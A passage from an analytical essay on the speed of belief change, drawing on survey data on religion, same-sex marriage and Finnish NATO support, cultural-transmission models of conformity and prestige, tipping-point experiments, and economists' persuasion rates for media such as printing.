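Replacement therefore accounts for 3.0 of the 6.7 points, and changes within generations account for the other 3.7. This split is somewhat arbitrary, because weighting the changes within generations by the 2007 population gives 2.6 and 4.1 instead. Either way, people in their twenties changed most. Pew attributes much of the longer decline in religion to younger, less religious generations replacing older ones, according to Christianity Daily's *U.S. Religious Trends Holding Steady, Not Surging Among Young Adults, Study Finds*.

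A large part of the change attributed to replacement is persuasion that happened before people were old enough to be surveyed. For example, someone who grows up Catholic and leaves the religion at 16 counts as a switcher in Pew's figures but as part of replacement in the decomposition, because they enter the adult population with no religion.

Generational replacement explains less of the change on same-sex marriage. About 43% of adults in 2021 had not reached 18 by 1996. If support among older adults had stayed at the 1996 average of 27%, overall support could have reached only 58%, even if every younger adult had been in favour. It reached 70%, so many older adults must have changed their minds. Using General Social Survey data from 1988 to 2006, the sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed about a third of the rise to replacement and two thirds to change within generations.

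Since 2022, the replacement of older adults by younger ones has raised support for same-sex marriage, while changes of mind among existing adults have lowered it. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 78% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, against 52% of those aged 55 and over. New adults and deaths should therefore have added roughly 0.4 points a year. Support fell six points in four years, so changes of mind must have lowered it by between seven and eight points.

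Replacement also has a maximum speed. About 1.6% of American adults turned 18 in the past year, and about 1.1% die each year. Even if every newcomer held a belief and everyone who died rejected it, the belief would take about 60 years to spread from 10% to 90% of adults, ignoring immigration. Real generations differ much less than that, so replacement normally takes far longer. Any forecast of mass change within a few years therefore implies that adults will change their minds.

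### Whether adults change their minds for good

An adult who answers a survey question differently two years later may have changed their mind, misread the question, been influenced by that week's news, or never had a firm opinion. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to distinguish these explanations using the General Social Survey's panels, in which the same people gave three interviews over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

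They compared two models. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, and whatever has happened since then moves it for good:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed tendency U, and each answer varies around it:

y(t) = U + v(t)

The models make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, the best guess is whatever they said in the second interview, and the first adds nothing. If they are settled, the best guess is the average of the two. Kiley and Vaisey combined these predictions in one equation:

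expected y₃ = α + φβ y₂ + (1 − φ)β y₁

Here β measures how predictable people's answers are. φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally informative, as they should be when views are settled, and rises towards 1 the more people update.

They ran this on 183 questions about politics, religion, race, family and social life. On 75 of them they found no sign of updating, and on most of the others φ was below 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were temporary departures from a settled view, the departure could have happened at either interview, so about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have kept the new answer at the third. In fact 147 did, which is evidence of lasting change in only about 18.

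On most questions, under 1% of people made a lasting change in opinion over two years, and the share never exceeded 5%. If 1% of people changed in two years, all in the same direction, the national figure would move by half a point a year, about as fast as generational replacement moves it.

Younger adults were more likely to change on some questions. Whether people called themselves liberal or conservative could still change permanently in their twenties, but not after 30. Views on abortion, race and gender were mostly settled before 18. Lasting changes were more common in habits and affiliations that other people help to maintain, such as churchgoing and party membership.

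Gay rights was the clearest exception. All six questions on the subject showed updating, and same-sex marriage had the highest φ in its group. Support for legalising marijuana also rose a great deal in those years, but mainly through replacement, a difference that a chart of the two national trends would not show.

The method has two limits that matter for judging forecasts. Mistakes in answering cannot be told apart from temporary changes of opinion, so they push φ towards 0.5 and hide some real updating. More importantly, α absorbs any shift that moves the whole population the same way, so a shock that pushed everyone five points in one direction could leave φ at 0.5. Kiley and Vaisey's results are therefore good evidence that American adults rarely made lasting changes in their views relative to one another between 2006 and 2014, but weaker evidence that an unusual event could not have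 moved them all together.

Other researchers objected to the short period studied. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that studies which follow people for much longer find lasting changes after major transitions in adult life. Lersch used six long-running panels to argue that early influences have lasting effects but people can still change later. But applying a different statistical method to more than 500 questions from the same American panels gave even stronger evidence that people's views are settled.

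The disagreement is now about how large the changes are. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that the disagreement arose because researchers debated whether people change at all, when the useful question is how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within a person's adult life was common but generally small compared with the differences between people. In the United States, such change was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree.

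### Finland and NATO

For 25 years, fewer than 30% of Finns wanted to join NATO. A majority wanted to join within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

| Date of poll | Finns in favour of membership |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 19% |
| Autumn 2021 | 26% |
| January 2022 | 28% |
| Late February 2022 | 53% |
| 4–15 March 2022 | 60% |
| 9–11 March 2022 | 62% |
| May 2022 | 76% |
| November 2022 | 78% |
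| 2024 | 83% |
| 31 March – 14 April 2026 | 73% |

These figures come from several pollsters who worded their questions differently, but the differences are tiny compared with the jump. The figures for autumn 2021 and 4–15 March (Haavisto (2022), *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine shifted the opinion of a majority of Finns*) and for November (RFE/RL, *Finnish Support For NATO Membership Rises To 78 Percent, Poll Shows*) come from the think tank EVA. The broadcaster Yle commissioned the polls of 2017, late February and 9–11 March, which MTV Uutiset reports. Yle's February interviews began just before the invasion and continued after it started, so 53% probably understates the immediate reaction. By May, a majority of every party's supporters backed joining NATO, according to AFP's *Overwhelming support for NATO bid among Finns* (2022).

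From January to May 2022, r was about 7 per year, more than 90 times the rate for same-sex marriage. At that speed a belief would go from 10% to 90% in about eight months. For the Nazi vote, r stayed below 1 per year before Hitler took office.

*Four rounds of the Finnish NATO debate* (Forsberg, 2023) examines why Finnish opinion shifted toward joining NATO, and finds practically no new argument in the public debate of 2022. Since the 1990s, advocates had been saying that membership would deter Russia, and opponents that it would provoke Russia. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the old case for joining far more convincing. Finns also remembered the Soviet attack on their country in the Winter War of 1939. In addition, Russia had just demanded that NATO take no new members, which threatened an option Finland had deliberately kept open.

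Earlier Russian wars had much weaker effects on Finnish support for joining NATO. Weckman (2023), in *Public opinion and NATO*, compared defence ministry surveys from before and after the wars of 2008, 2014 and 2022. Support barely rose after Russia fought Georgia in 2008, though more people became undecided. It rose clearly after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 but soon declined, probably because Finns were paying less attention to Ukraine.

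Most of the 2022 rise in support has lasted. University of Helsinki's *Survey* found 83% in favour of NATO membership in 2024, a year after Finland joined. University of Helsinki's *Finns expect decision-makers to clear tensions in the international system* reports a fall to 73% two years later, which the researchers link to doubts about the United States and tensions within the alliance. That decline has an r of −0.30, which is fast compared with changes in American moral opinion, but support is still 45 points above its January 2022 level. Membership probably helped sustain support, because opponents now have to argue for leaving the alliance rather than for staying out of it.

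### What separates slow changes from fast ones

Finns wanted to be safe from Russia in both 2021 and 2022. The invasion of Ukraine changed their view of how to achieve this, so they could change their answer on joining NATO without changing their values. Since 1995 their governments had said they would reconsider if the situation changed fundamentally, and many citizens may have held the same conditional opinion. A peacetime poll records only what people with such an opinion want in peacetime. No single event could have changed opinion on same-sex marriage in this way, because people disagreed about what marriage is for.

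Political leaders seem to affect how far an opinion spreads more than when it starts to change. *Bottom-up foreign policy* (Forsberg 2024) describes the Finnish public changing its mind about NATO membership before the politicians did. EVA's March poll supports this account, as 48% of Finns said they would back membership even if the country's leaders did not. But for years before that, most parties had opposed joining because voters did, and voters had opposed it partly because the parties did. Once both had changed their minds, Finland's tradition of consensus on foreign policy made it hard to keep opposing membership, and parliament approved the application by 188 votes to 8.

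The American case is similar in its early stages. Kiley and Vaisey expected updating on gay rights because Democratic leaders, including President Obama, came out for same-sex marriage during their study. But Gallup had already found a majority in favour in May 2011, a year before Obama's announcement. The Supreme Court's ruling of June 2015, which legalised such marriages nationwide, also had no visible effect on support, which was 60% in May and 58% in July. Leaders may have had more influence on the recent reversal. Republican support fell while conservative politicians campaigned against diversity programmes, and Democratic support did not change. But the politicians could also have been following their voters, and the polls alone cannot show which came first.

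Personal contact is probably part of the reason so many adults changed their minds about gay rights. In a 2013 Pew survey, 14% of Americans said they had changed their minds in favour of same-sex marriage, and about a third of these said it was because they knew someone gay. People are not always right about what persuaded them, as Stark found with religious converts, and gay people may come out first to friends who are already sympathetic. Still, personal contact may reach more people here than it does in religion, because a sect spreads through its members' friends and can run out of social circles to enter, whereas gay people are born into families of every kind, including those a campaigner would never reach.

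Opinions tied to a person's identity are the hardest to move. The 2026 Helsinki survey found that Finns regard NATO as a guarantee of security, not an expression of their values, and *Finland and Sweden's Move to NATO* (Forsberg 2022) describes the earlier opposition as "wide but not deep". In American religion, identity has both caused change and limited it. Hout and Fischer argued from the panel data that liberals tended to drop their religious label as churches became more involved in conservative politics, while their belief in God changed much less. If people with the weakest ties to a church left first, those who remain are less likely to leave, and the number with no religion would stop growing well short of a majority.

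## Models of conformity and prestige

Someone who changes their mind may have weighed the arguments, noticed that most of their friends had already changed theirs, or followed a person they admire. A poll records the same answer in each case, but the reason matters to a forecaster because it affects when the spread of a belief speeds up and when it stalls. Since the 1970s, anthropologists and biologists have modeled these effects with simple equations in which people copy beliefs from one another with some bias. "Bias" here means only that the copying isn't random, whether or not the belief is true.

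### Copying at random and copying what appeals

Let p be the share of a population that holds a new belief, while everyone else holds an old one. In each time step, which could be a month or a year, everyone copies the belief of one other person chosen at random. The chance of copying the new belief is p, so the share after the step is, on average, still p. In a large population, this unbiased copying leaves the share almost unchanged from one step to the next.

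A village of 100 people can still drift by luck toward one belief until the other disappears. The chance that the new belief spreads to everyone equals its starting share, so it is 1% if the belief starts with one convert in the village and practically zero if it starts with one in a country of 100 million.

Now suppose people find the new belief more appealing, whoever holds it, which researchers call content bias. Non-believers who meet a believer convert with probability a, and believers who meet a non-believer lapse with probability b. In each step, p(1 − p) of the population are non-believers meeting a believer, and the same share are believers meeting a non-believer, so

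change in p = a p(1 − p) − b p(1 − p) = s p(1 − p)

where s = a − b. This is the logistic curve again, and for small values s is almost the same number as r. Only the difference between a and b matters. Stark's rate of 0.034 a year for early Christianity would result if 3.4% of pagans converted after meeting a Christian and no Christian ever lapsed, or if 23.4% converted and 20% lapsed. A growth rate alone therefore gives little idea of how persuasive a belief is.

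The equation treats every belief as a yes or no, although many opinions come in degrees. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, worked out when this simplification is safe. In their model a belief is a number between 0 and 1, and people tend to round what they learn from others towards one of the two ends. For example, people may believe that the moon is a conscious being or that it is a big rock, but hardly anyone settles on a mixture. If the pull towards the ends is much stronger than the preference for one end over the other, the population soon splits into two camps, and the yes-or-no equation describes what follows. The equation probably works less well for opinions such as how high taxes should be, where people are comfortable in the middle.

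### Following the majority

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) gives the example of an immigrant to a country where 60% of people eat with chopsticks. An immigrant who copies someone at random has a 60% chance of using them too, while a conformist has a higher chance. Conformist transmission, in the technical sense, requires this extra tendency to copy the majority, so it is stricter than conformity in the everyday sense. Someone who ends up with the majority view because most of the people they met held it has not conformed in the technical sense.

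Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of this theory, gave a simple way for it to happen. A person looks at three others and adopts whatever at least two of them believe. The chance of adopting the new belief is then

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is about 10% when the belief's share is 20%, and 65% when its share is 60%. Subtracting p gives the change in one step, p(1 − p)(2p − 1). If people use this rule only a fraction D of the time, and otherwise copy one person at random, the change is D times as large. Adding content bias gives

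change in p = p(1 − p) [s + D(2p − 1)]

The part in square brackets is roughly the r an observer would measure at that moment. It is about s − D when the belief is rare, s when half the population holds it, and s + D when almost everyone does. Conformity lowers r until half the population holds the belief and raises it after that.

If s is larger than D, the belief spreads from any starting share. If s is smaller than D, it spreads only above

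p* = (1 − s/D) / 2

With s = 0.05 and D = 0.10, p* is 25%. A belief that starts with 20% support therefore dies out, even though people find it more appealing than the alternative. This threshold is a property of the whole population, in which everyone follows the same rule, whereas in Granovetter's model of crowds each person has their own threshold.

Near p*, small differences in appeal decide whether a belief grows or shrinks. Kokotajlo's message that replicates 10% better than its rivals might raise s from 0.05 to 0.055, which lowers p* from 25% to 22.5%. A belief with 24% support would then grow instead of shrinking, but very slowly at first, and it would need about 70 steps to reach half the population.

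Conformity also slows the early spread of beliefs that succeed and speeds up their later spread. With s = 0.12 and continuous time, and without conformity, a belief takes about 38 steps to go from 1% to 50% and another 38 to go from 50% to 99%. With D = 0.10, the two halves take about 122 and 25 steps. Most of the delay comes at the start, because the belief takes 88 steps to go from 1% to 10%, compared with 20 without conformity. Anyone who measured r while the belief was at 1% would get 0.022 and forecast a slow spread, but r would rise to 0.12 by the halfway point.

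Kunst and Mesoudi use a different formula for conformity. If x is the share with one belief and y the share with the other, the chance of adopting the first is

P = x^f / (x^f + y^f)

When f is 1, P equals x and copying is unbiased. When f is 2, people copy a 60% majority 69% of the time. Each step multiplies the logit of x by f, so even weak conformity compounds. With f = 1.1, a 60% majority reaches 99% in about 25 steps.

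When about half the population holds a belief, the two formulas agree if f = 1 + D/2, so D = 0.10 matches f = 1.05. They differ for very rare beliefs. If one person in a million holds a belief, others are about 10% less likely to adopt it than under random copying if D is 0.10, and about half as likely if f is 1.05. Under the second formula, a belief that starts with a handful of people in a large country is very unlikely to spread, however appealing it is.

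New religions nevertheless do start that way, probably because people respond to the majority in their own neighbourhood or circle of friends, as Kunst and Mesoudi point out, rather than the majority in the whole country. In Stark's accounts of conversion, a believer could be one person in a thousand in the city but one of three at the dinner table. Local majorities also influenced the choice of contraception in rural Korea. The government promoted several methods equally, but researchers found "pill villages", "IUD villages" and even "vasectomy villages", although the villages were in contact with each other.

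### Why Henrich thought people mostly copy

The models so far assume that beliefs pass between people. Many economists and some anthropologists have instead assumed that people work out for themselves what is in their interest. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that this second assumption produces an adoption curve of the wrong shape.

Henrich, in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, imagines a farmer who plants a small patch with a new kind of wheat and compares the yields. If the new seed does clearly better, the farmer switches to it, and if it does clearly worse, the farmer goes back to the old one. An unclear result changes nothing. If A is the chance of a clearly good result and B the chance of a clearly bad one, then

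change in p = A(1 − p) − B p

This change is largest when p is zero and shrinks steadily as p rises. For example, suppose the new seed's advantage is half the size of the usual random variation, and farmers need to see a difference twice that large to switch. Then A is 0.31 and B is 0.07. The share of farmers using the new seed reaches 31% after one season, 50% after two and 62% after three, then levels off at 82%. The curve has no slow start, so it looks like the top half of an S. Beliefs spread by broadcast follow the same kind of curve.

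Most real adoption curves are S-shaped. Henrich cites a literature of over 3,000 studies, covering fertiliser, teaching methods, giving up smoking and much else. The classic case is hybrid corn in two Iowa farming communities, where it took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 99%. In those last six years the logistic growth rate, r, was about 1.0 per year. If 1% of farmers planted it at the start, r was about 0.36 in the first nine years.

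Henrich then let people both learn for themselves and copy others. If they do each equally often, an S-curve appears only when the bias in copying is larger than A + B, which is 0.38 in the wheat example. He concluded that copying must be the stronger force in most of the recorded cases. The slow start of hybrid corn also suggested a little conformity. So did the fact that innovations governments had paid people to adopt often spread without further payments once 20 to 30% had adopted them.

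He had other evidence that people copy without checking the costs and benefits. Bottle-feeding spread through poor countries although it made more infants ill than breastfeeding did. Small farmers in the Netherlands copied large, respected farms even when the methods did not suit their land. Most adoption curves started slowly, but some did not, such as the one for doctors who worked in isolation and began to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline.

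The argument is strong against models in which people learn entirely alone, but weaker against models in which they learn about costs and benefits from each other. A farmer who has never seen hybrid corn growing cannot judge it, and is more likely to have seen it if many neighbours grow it. That alone would produce an S-curve, even if every farmer then made a careful decision. The economist Zvi Griliches found in 1957 that hybrid corn spread faster in states where it was more profitable, so profit surely influenced farmers' choices. Henrich considers a related objection, that some people are more adventurous than others, and shows that adding such differences to his wheat model still does not produce an S-curve. He grants that other models of individual learning can produce one, for instance if people's dislike of risk varies in a particular way, but he finds those assumptions too narrow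 to explain so many S-curves.

The Finnish polls on NATO show the other shape. Support jumped at once and then rose more and more slowly, as one would expect if millions of people responded separately to the same news.

### Copying the people others copy

Francisco Gil-White and Henrich explained prestige in 2001 as a by-product of learning. Skilled people attract followers, who defer to them in return for the chance to watch and learn. They do so freely, which distinguishes this deference from obedience to the powerful. Because it is often hard to tell who is good at hunting, farming or healing, a newcomer can save effort by looking at whom others already follow. The preference for copying people whom others copy or defer to is called prestige bias. It can also lead people to copy someone in areas where that person has no special skill, as when fans of Michael Jordan choose the cologne he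 uses.

Even young children seem to learn more readily from people whom others watch. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* (Egozi and Ram, 2024) describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds saw bystanders watch one adult for ten seconds and ignore another. The odds that a child would learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one.

Egozi and Ram turned the idea into a model. In each round, everyone chooses one role model from the previous generation, one person after another. The chance of choosing a particular role model is proportional to

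α × (how successful the role model looks) + (1 − α) × (number who have already chosen that role model)

When α is 1, only apparent success counts. When α is close to 0, whoever gets the first few followers tends to get many more.

Strong prestige bias makes a population behave as if it were much smaller. N people who choose in this way produce as much random variation as αN + (1 − α) people who ignore prestige. If we call this effective number M, a belief with starting share x and an advantage s in apparent success takes over with probability

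(1 − e^(−2sMx)) / (1 − e^(−2sM))

The table applies Egozi and Ram's formulas to a population of 1,000 in which one person holds a new belief. People who hold it look either 0.5% more or 0.5% less successful than others.

| Weight on success (α) | Effective number of people | Chance of takeover if holders look more successful | Chance of takeover if holders look less successful | Average rounds a takeover lasts |
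|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no prestige bias) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 1,700 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1 in 950 | 1 in 1,060 | 22 |

Prestige makes it less likely that a better belief will take over, but the takeovers that do happen are much faster. It also gives worse beliefs a real chance of taking over. When α is 0.01, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck rather than on the belief's merits. If people looked only at prestige, the new belief's expected share would stay constant, as it does with random copying, but its share in individual populations would swing much further in both directions. Forecasters can therefore learn little from the average speed of past movements about how extreme the fastest ones can be.

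The result requires that admired people start out no more likely than others to hold the new belief. If they start out more likely to hold it, their prestige works like extra appeal, and Henrich counts it as part of s. That fits Tahiti, where Pomare's conversion pulled the whole island in one direction. For the same reason, it matters whether people come to treat AI systems as authorities.

Prestige may matter less in populations made up of separate groups. *Do Transmission Mechanisms or Social Systems Drive Cultural Dynamics* (Nunn, Thrall and colleagues, 2009) simulated 144 groups of animals, with individuals sometimes moving between groups. Neither copying high-ranking animals nor copying the majority significantly affected whether a new habit died out. Habits were more likely to die out when groups were smaller, death rates were higher or learning was less frequent. The animals were simulated,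 and the researchers kept the average rate of learning about the same under each rule. Still, the result suggests that contact between individuals can matter more than their preferences about whom to copy.

### Tipping points and stubborn minorities

The best-known experimental evidence for a tipping point comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups. In each round, group members formed random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each pair earned money if their names matched and lost money otherwise. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added people of their own who always typed the same alternative.

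In the five groups where these confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The result matched a model in which people remember roughly their last dozen meetings and pick the name most likely to pay. In the model, the tipping point for large populations is 24.3%. It depends on how many meetings people remember, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure. The experiment gives only a rough estimate of the tipping point, since the largest minority that failed was 21% and there were only ten groups.

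The participants also had an unusually strong reason to match, because they lost money whenever they didn't. People have a similar reason to use the same language or currency as those around them, but this applies only partly to most religious and political beliefs. Iran's last Zoroastrians faced similar pressure to match the people around them, but a voter who can change parties in secret does not.

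The confederates' stubbornness probably mattered as much as their numbers, and the conformity equation can show how much. Suppose that the new belief has no special appeal, but a share c of the population holds it and never gives it up. The others copy as before, following the majority of three people a fraction D of the time. The new belief can get stuck at a share p below one half only if

c = D p(1 − 2p) / [1 + D p(1 − 2p)]

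The right-hand side is largest when p is one quarter, where it equals D / (8 + D). If c is larger than that, the belief never stalls and eventually takes over. With D = 1, meaning everyone else always follows the majority of three, the stubborn minority must be just over 11% of the population. With D = 0.10 the threshold falls to just over 1.2%, although a minority of 2% would still take roughly 60 steps to win over half the population. Without any conformity, a stubborn minority of any size eventually takes over.

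This helps explain why published estimates of the tipping point differ so much. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social contagion models on hypergraphs* gives a range of 10 to 40% from theory, observation and experiments, but also cites changes in English and Spanish usage where 0.3% was enough. In a simulation of 1,000 people, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* found rapid spread when the committed minority was above 25%, and none within 50,000 steps when it was below 19%. Between those levels, the outcome depended on how many people liked to try new things.

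Real movements rarely have members who never waver. Many of Soka Gakkai's recruits drifted away within years, and a movement like that has much less influence for its size. Centola and colleagues had in mind paid commenters who steer online discussion for the Chinese government, and AI accounts would never tire in that role.

### How strongly people conform

In laboratory studies, people conform in the strict sense, though less than the simplest models assume. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of experiments. Some participants do not conform at all, and on average people conform less than would earn them the most money. They conform mainly after joining a new group whose members already know the local conditions, and less when conditions have just changed for everybody and the majority may be out of date. D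 is therefore not a fixed feature of human nature, and it should be lower during an upheaval, when old majorities have lost their authority.

In one of these experiments, published by Charles Efferson and colleagues in 2008, participants chose repeatedly between two technologies and could see only how many others had chosen each. Some followed the majority more than proportionally, while the rest ignored the numbers. A mixture like this lowers D in the equation. If a third of people always copied the majority among three people and everyone else copied at random, D would be about 0.33.

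People are selective about prestige too, more so than the Michael Jordan example suggests. According to Derex and colleagues, participants copied high-status people only when they could not see success directly and status was a reliable sign of it. They also preferred people whose prestige came from the same field of knowledge.

Conformity may be weaker outside the laboratory. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, note that participants in the experiments that convincingly showed conformity saw an exact count of other people's choices on a screen, immediately and without effort. Attempts to find the same behaviour in everyday life had mostly failed. Children also stopped following the majority when a minority seemed to know more or made a plainly better choice.

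In Henrich's version of the model, s cannot exceed 1 − D, so no rare belief could spread through a well-mixed population if D were above one half. Rare beliefs do sometimes spread, so people must conform less than that, or conform mainly within small circles.

### What a curve can and cannot reveal

Acerbi and colleagues found that people who do not conform can still produce the S-shaped curve expected from conformity. The curve, a possible measure of conformity, plots how likely people are to adopt a belief against the share who already hold it. Random copying produces a straight line instead. They simulated populations of 100 under ten rules, 1,000 times each, and the results from two rules without any conformity fitted an S better than a straight line.

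In one model, everyone copied at random from the same few people. Five people are more likely than a hundred to agree by chance, so the majority view in a small group is often more common there than in the whole population, and everyone else adopts it at that higher rate. In the other model, people preferred one of the two options. Prestige and content bias can therefore both look like conformity.

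Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018) disagreed in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*. They reran the simulations and showed that the S-curve in the second case came from starting every population with an even split and then combining runs in which people preferred different options. Each kind of run gave a straight line on its own. The first case did produce an S-curve, but only in populations of 100 or fewer with five or fewer people to copy, and they thought researchers would notice such a small group of leaders.

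Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’* that small groups with a few leaders are common and that most studies had not ruled them out. They also argued that the S-shaped curve in a well-known study of great tits might have arisen without conformity. They withdrew that point in an *Author Correction* (2019) because they had used the total observations made by all 367 birds instead of the roughly six made by each bird.

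Smaldino and colleagues seem right that a carefully recorded S-shaped curve is decent evidence of conformity in animals. But historians of religion and politics lack such records. Nobody knows, for example, what each Egyptian's neighbours believed in the year that person became a Christian. Historians have only the share of believers over time, which is a different and even less informative curve. Content bias produces an S-shaped curve over time without any conformity, and independent conversions can too, as with Bulliet's family trees. This also weakens Henrich's argument, since he inferred how individuals learn from this kind of curve.

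Researchers can still use a curve over time to rule out some explanations. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, simulated several ways of passing on culture and tested whether the results could be used to distinguish them. Changes over time were more informative than a snapshot, and conformity was easier to detect in larger populations. But many processes produced nearly the same patterns, so they advise researchers to exclude the explanations that do not fit and not to expect only one to remain.

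The spread of Christianity in Egypt allows a rough test of this kind. If Stark's r of 0.034 a year is right for the early period, when Christians were rare, then s − D was 0.034. If D was 0.10 a year, s must have been 0.134, and growth should have accelerated sharply as Christians became common. Christians would then have gone from the 20–30% share that Depauw and Clarysse estimate for around 313 to a majority in 8 to 14 years, compared with 25 to 41 years without conformity. Depauw and Clarysse's evidence from personal names suggests a majority around 350, some 37 years later. Imperial favour should also have sped up growth in this later period, which makes strong conformity even less likely. The names are an imperfect record and Stark's early rate is an estimate, but strong conformity to the majority of the whole province looks unlikely.

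American opinion on same-sex marriage fits the conformity model only at first. The value of r tripled after 2009, but if conformity had been the cause, r should have kept rising once supporters were in the majority. Instead it fell to 0.074 between 2015 and 2021.

Neither case rules out conformity within families, congregations or parties. In the fourth century the people of Maiuma converted together, and since 2022 Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on same-sex marriage. When many small groups tip at different times, the national total can rise as smoothly as it would if the majority influenced nobody.

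## What earlier media did to the speed of persuasion

The copying models assume that people learn beliefs from those around them, but a printing press, radio transmitter or television channel lets one source directly reach thousands or millions of people at once. Burtell and Woodside expect AI to speed up belief change for the same reason. Economists have measured how much several of these earlier media changed people's behavior. The printing press seems to have had the largest effect, but town councils and princes also contributed greatly to the change it helped cause.

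### The persuasion rate

A leaflet that reaches every voter and a channel that few people watch cannot be compared by how many votes each one moved. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, put studies like these on one scale, the persuasion rate. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and were not already convinced. Researchers compare a treatment group T with a control group C:

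f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y₀)

Here y is the share of a group that does what the message asks, and e is the share that receives it. y₀ is the share that would have done it without any message, and researchers usually use y_C in its place.

For example, canvassers in New Haven visited randomly chosen homes before the 1998 congressional election and urged people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% in the treatment group and 44.8% in the control group, but the canvassers had reached only 27.9% of the people on their list. So

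f = 100 × 0.024 / 0.279 × 1 / 0.552 = 15.6%

The rate for cards sent by post with the same information was 1.0%.

| Message | What it changed | Difference | Share reached | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A county's first newspaper, US, 1869–1928 | Turnout | +1.0 point | 25% | 12.9% |
| Arrival of television, US, 1940s–1950s | Turnout | −2.0 points | 80% | 4.4% |
| Doorstep canvassing, New Haven, 1998 | Turnout | +2.4 points | 28% | 15.6% |
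| Independent TV station, Russia, 1999 | Vote for anti-Putin parties | +6.3 points | 47% | 7.7% |
| Fox News on cable, US, 2000 | Republican vote | +0.4 points | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Free *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | Reported Democratic vote | +11.2 points | 94% | 19.5% |

The newer media in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's figures are no more persuasive than the older ones, and a stranger at the door does better than most of them. The *Post* moved votes 28 times as far as Fox News, mainly because nearly everyone in that experiment received the paper and few people in the Fox towns watched the channel. (The formula above would give Fox about 25%. The published 11.6% allows for viewers who would otherwise have stayed at home as well as those who switched parties.)

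These rates are probably too high. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the chance that a message changes someone's behaviour. Turnout is also easier to change than people's choice of candidate. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. Effects can also fade quickly. When a campaign for governor of Texas ran television advertisements in randomly chosen markets, the candidate's ratings rose strongly but soon fell back.

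### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and by 1500 printers were at work in 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities. Cheaper paper and ink helped cut the price of books by about 85%. Martin Luther published his Ninety-five Theses against Church abuses in 1517, and his writings sold more than 300,000 copies in the next three years. Fewer than one person in ten could read, but the reformers' pamphlets were only about eight pages long, short enough to read aloud in a tavern or a square. Earlier reformers such as Jan Hus had made similar complaints without a press, and the authorities crushed their movements or confined them to isolated sects.

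In *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the economist Jared Rubin tested whether cities that had a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. Printers had favored large cities and those with universities and bishops, whose clergy bought many of the early books. Rubin found no simple link between presses and Protestantism. After he allowed for differences in size, government, trade and distance from the reformers in Wittenberg and Zürich, cities with a press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. There was no clear difference by 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most.

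Rubin then looked for a non-religious reason why some cities had presses. Gutenberg's former assistants kept the alloy for casting type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, and a city close to Mainz was more likely to have a press than a similar city farther away. He used distance from Mainz to predict which cities would have a press, then used those predictions to compare the cities' later religion. By this method, a press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The journal version, *Printing and Protestants* (2014), gives 29 points as the minimum for 1600.

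The second set of estimates is up to four or five times as large as the first. Rubin attributes the gap to presses being common where the Church was strong, which hid their effect in the simpler comparison. The gap could also arise because cities near Mainz differed in some way he did not measure, though distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops, governed themselves or grew quickly. His direct evidence on pamphlets is weaker. Of the German-speaking cities that printed a religious pamphlet before 1530, 43% had converted by then, compared with 30% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that presses helped the Reformation spread than to rely on the figure of 52 points. According to *The reformation and the book*, what was true of German printing may not hold for the rest of Europe.

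Rubin and three colleagues later studied a rival explanation, Luther's personal contacts. *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations* (Becker, Hsiao and colleagues, 2020) uses 234 letters that Luther sent or received outside his home towns, the places he visited, and the home towns of students at Wittenberg. The data stop at 1522 because the first towns formally adopted the reforms in 1523, so adoption could not have caused the contacts. By 1530, 36% of the towns with any such contact were Protestant, against 6% of those without. *Luther's network of relationships was crucial to the early spread* (2025), from the German science news service idw, gives separate figures for each kind of contact.

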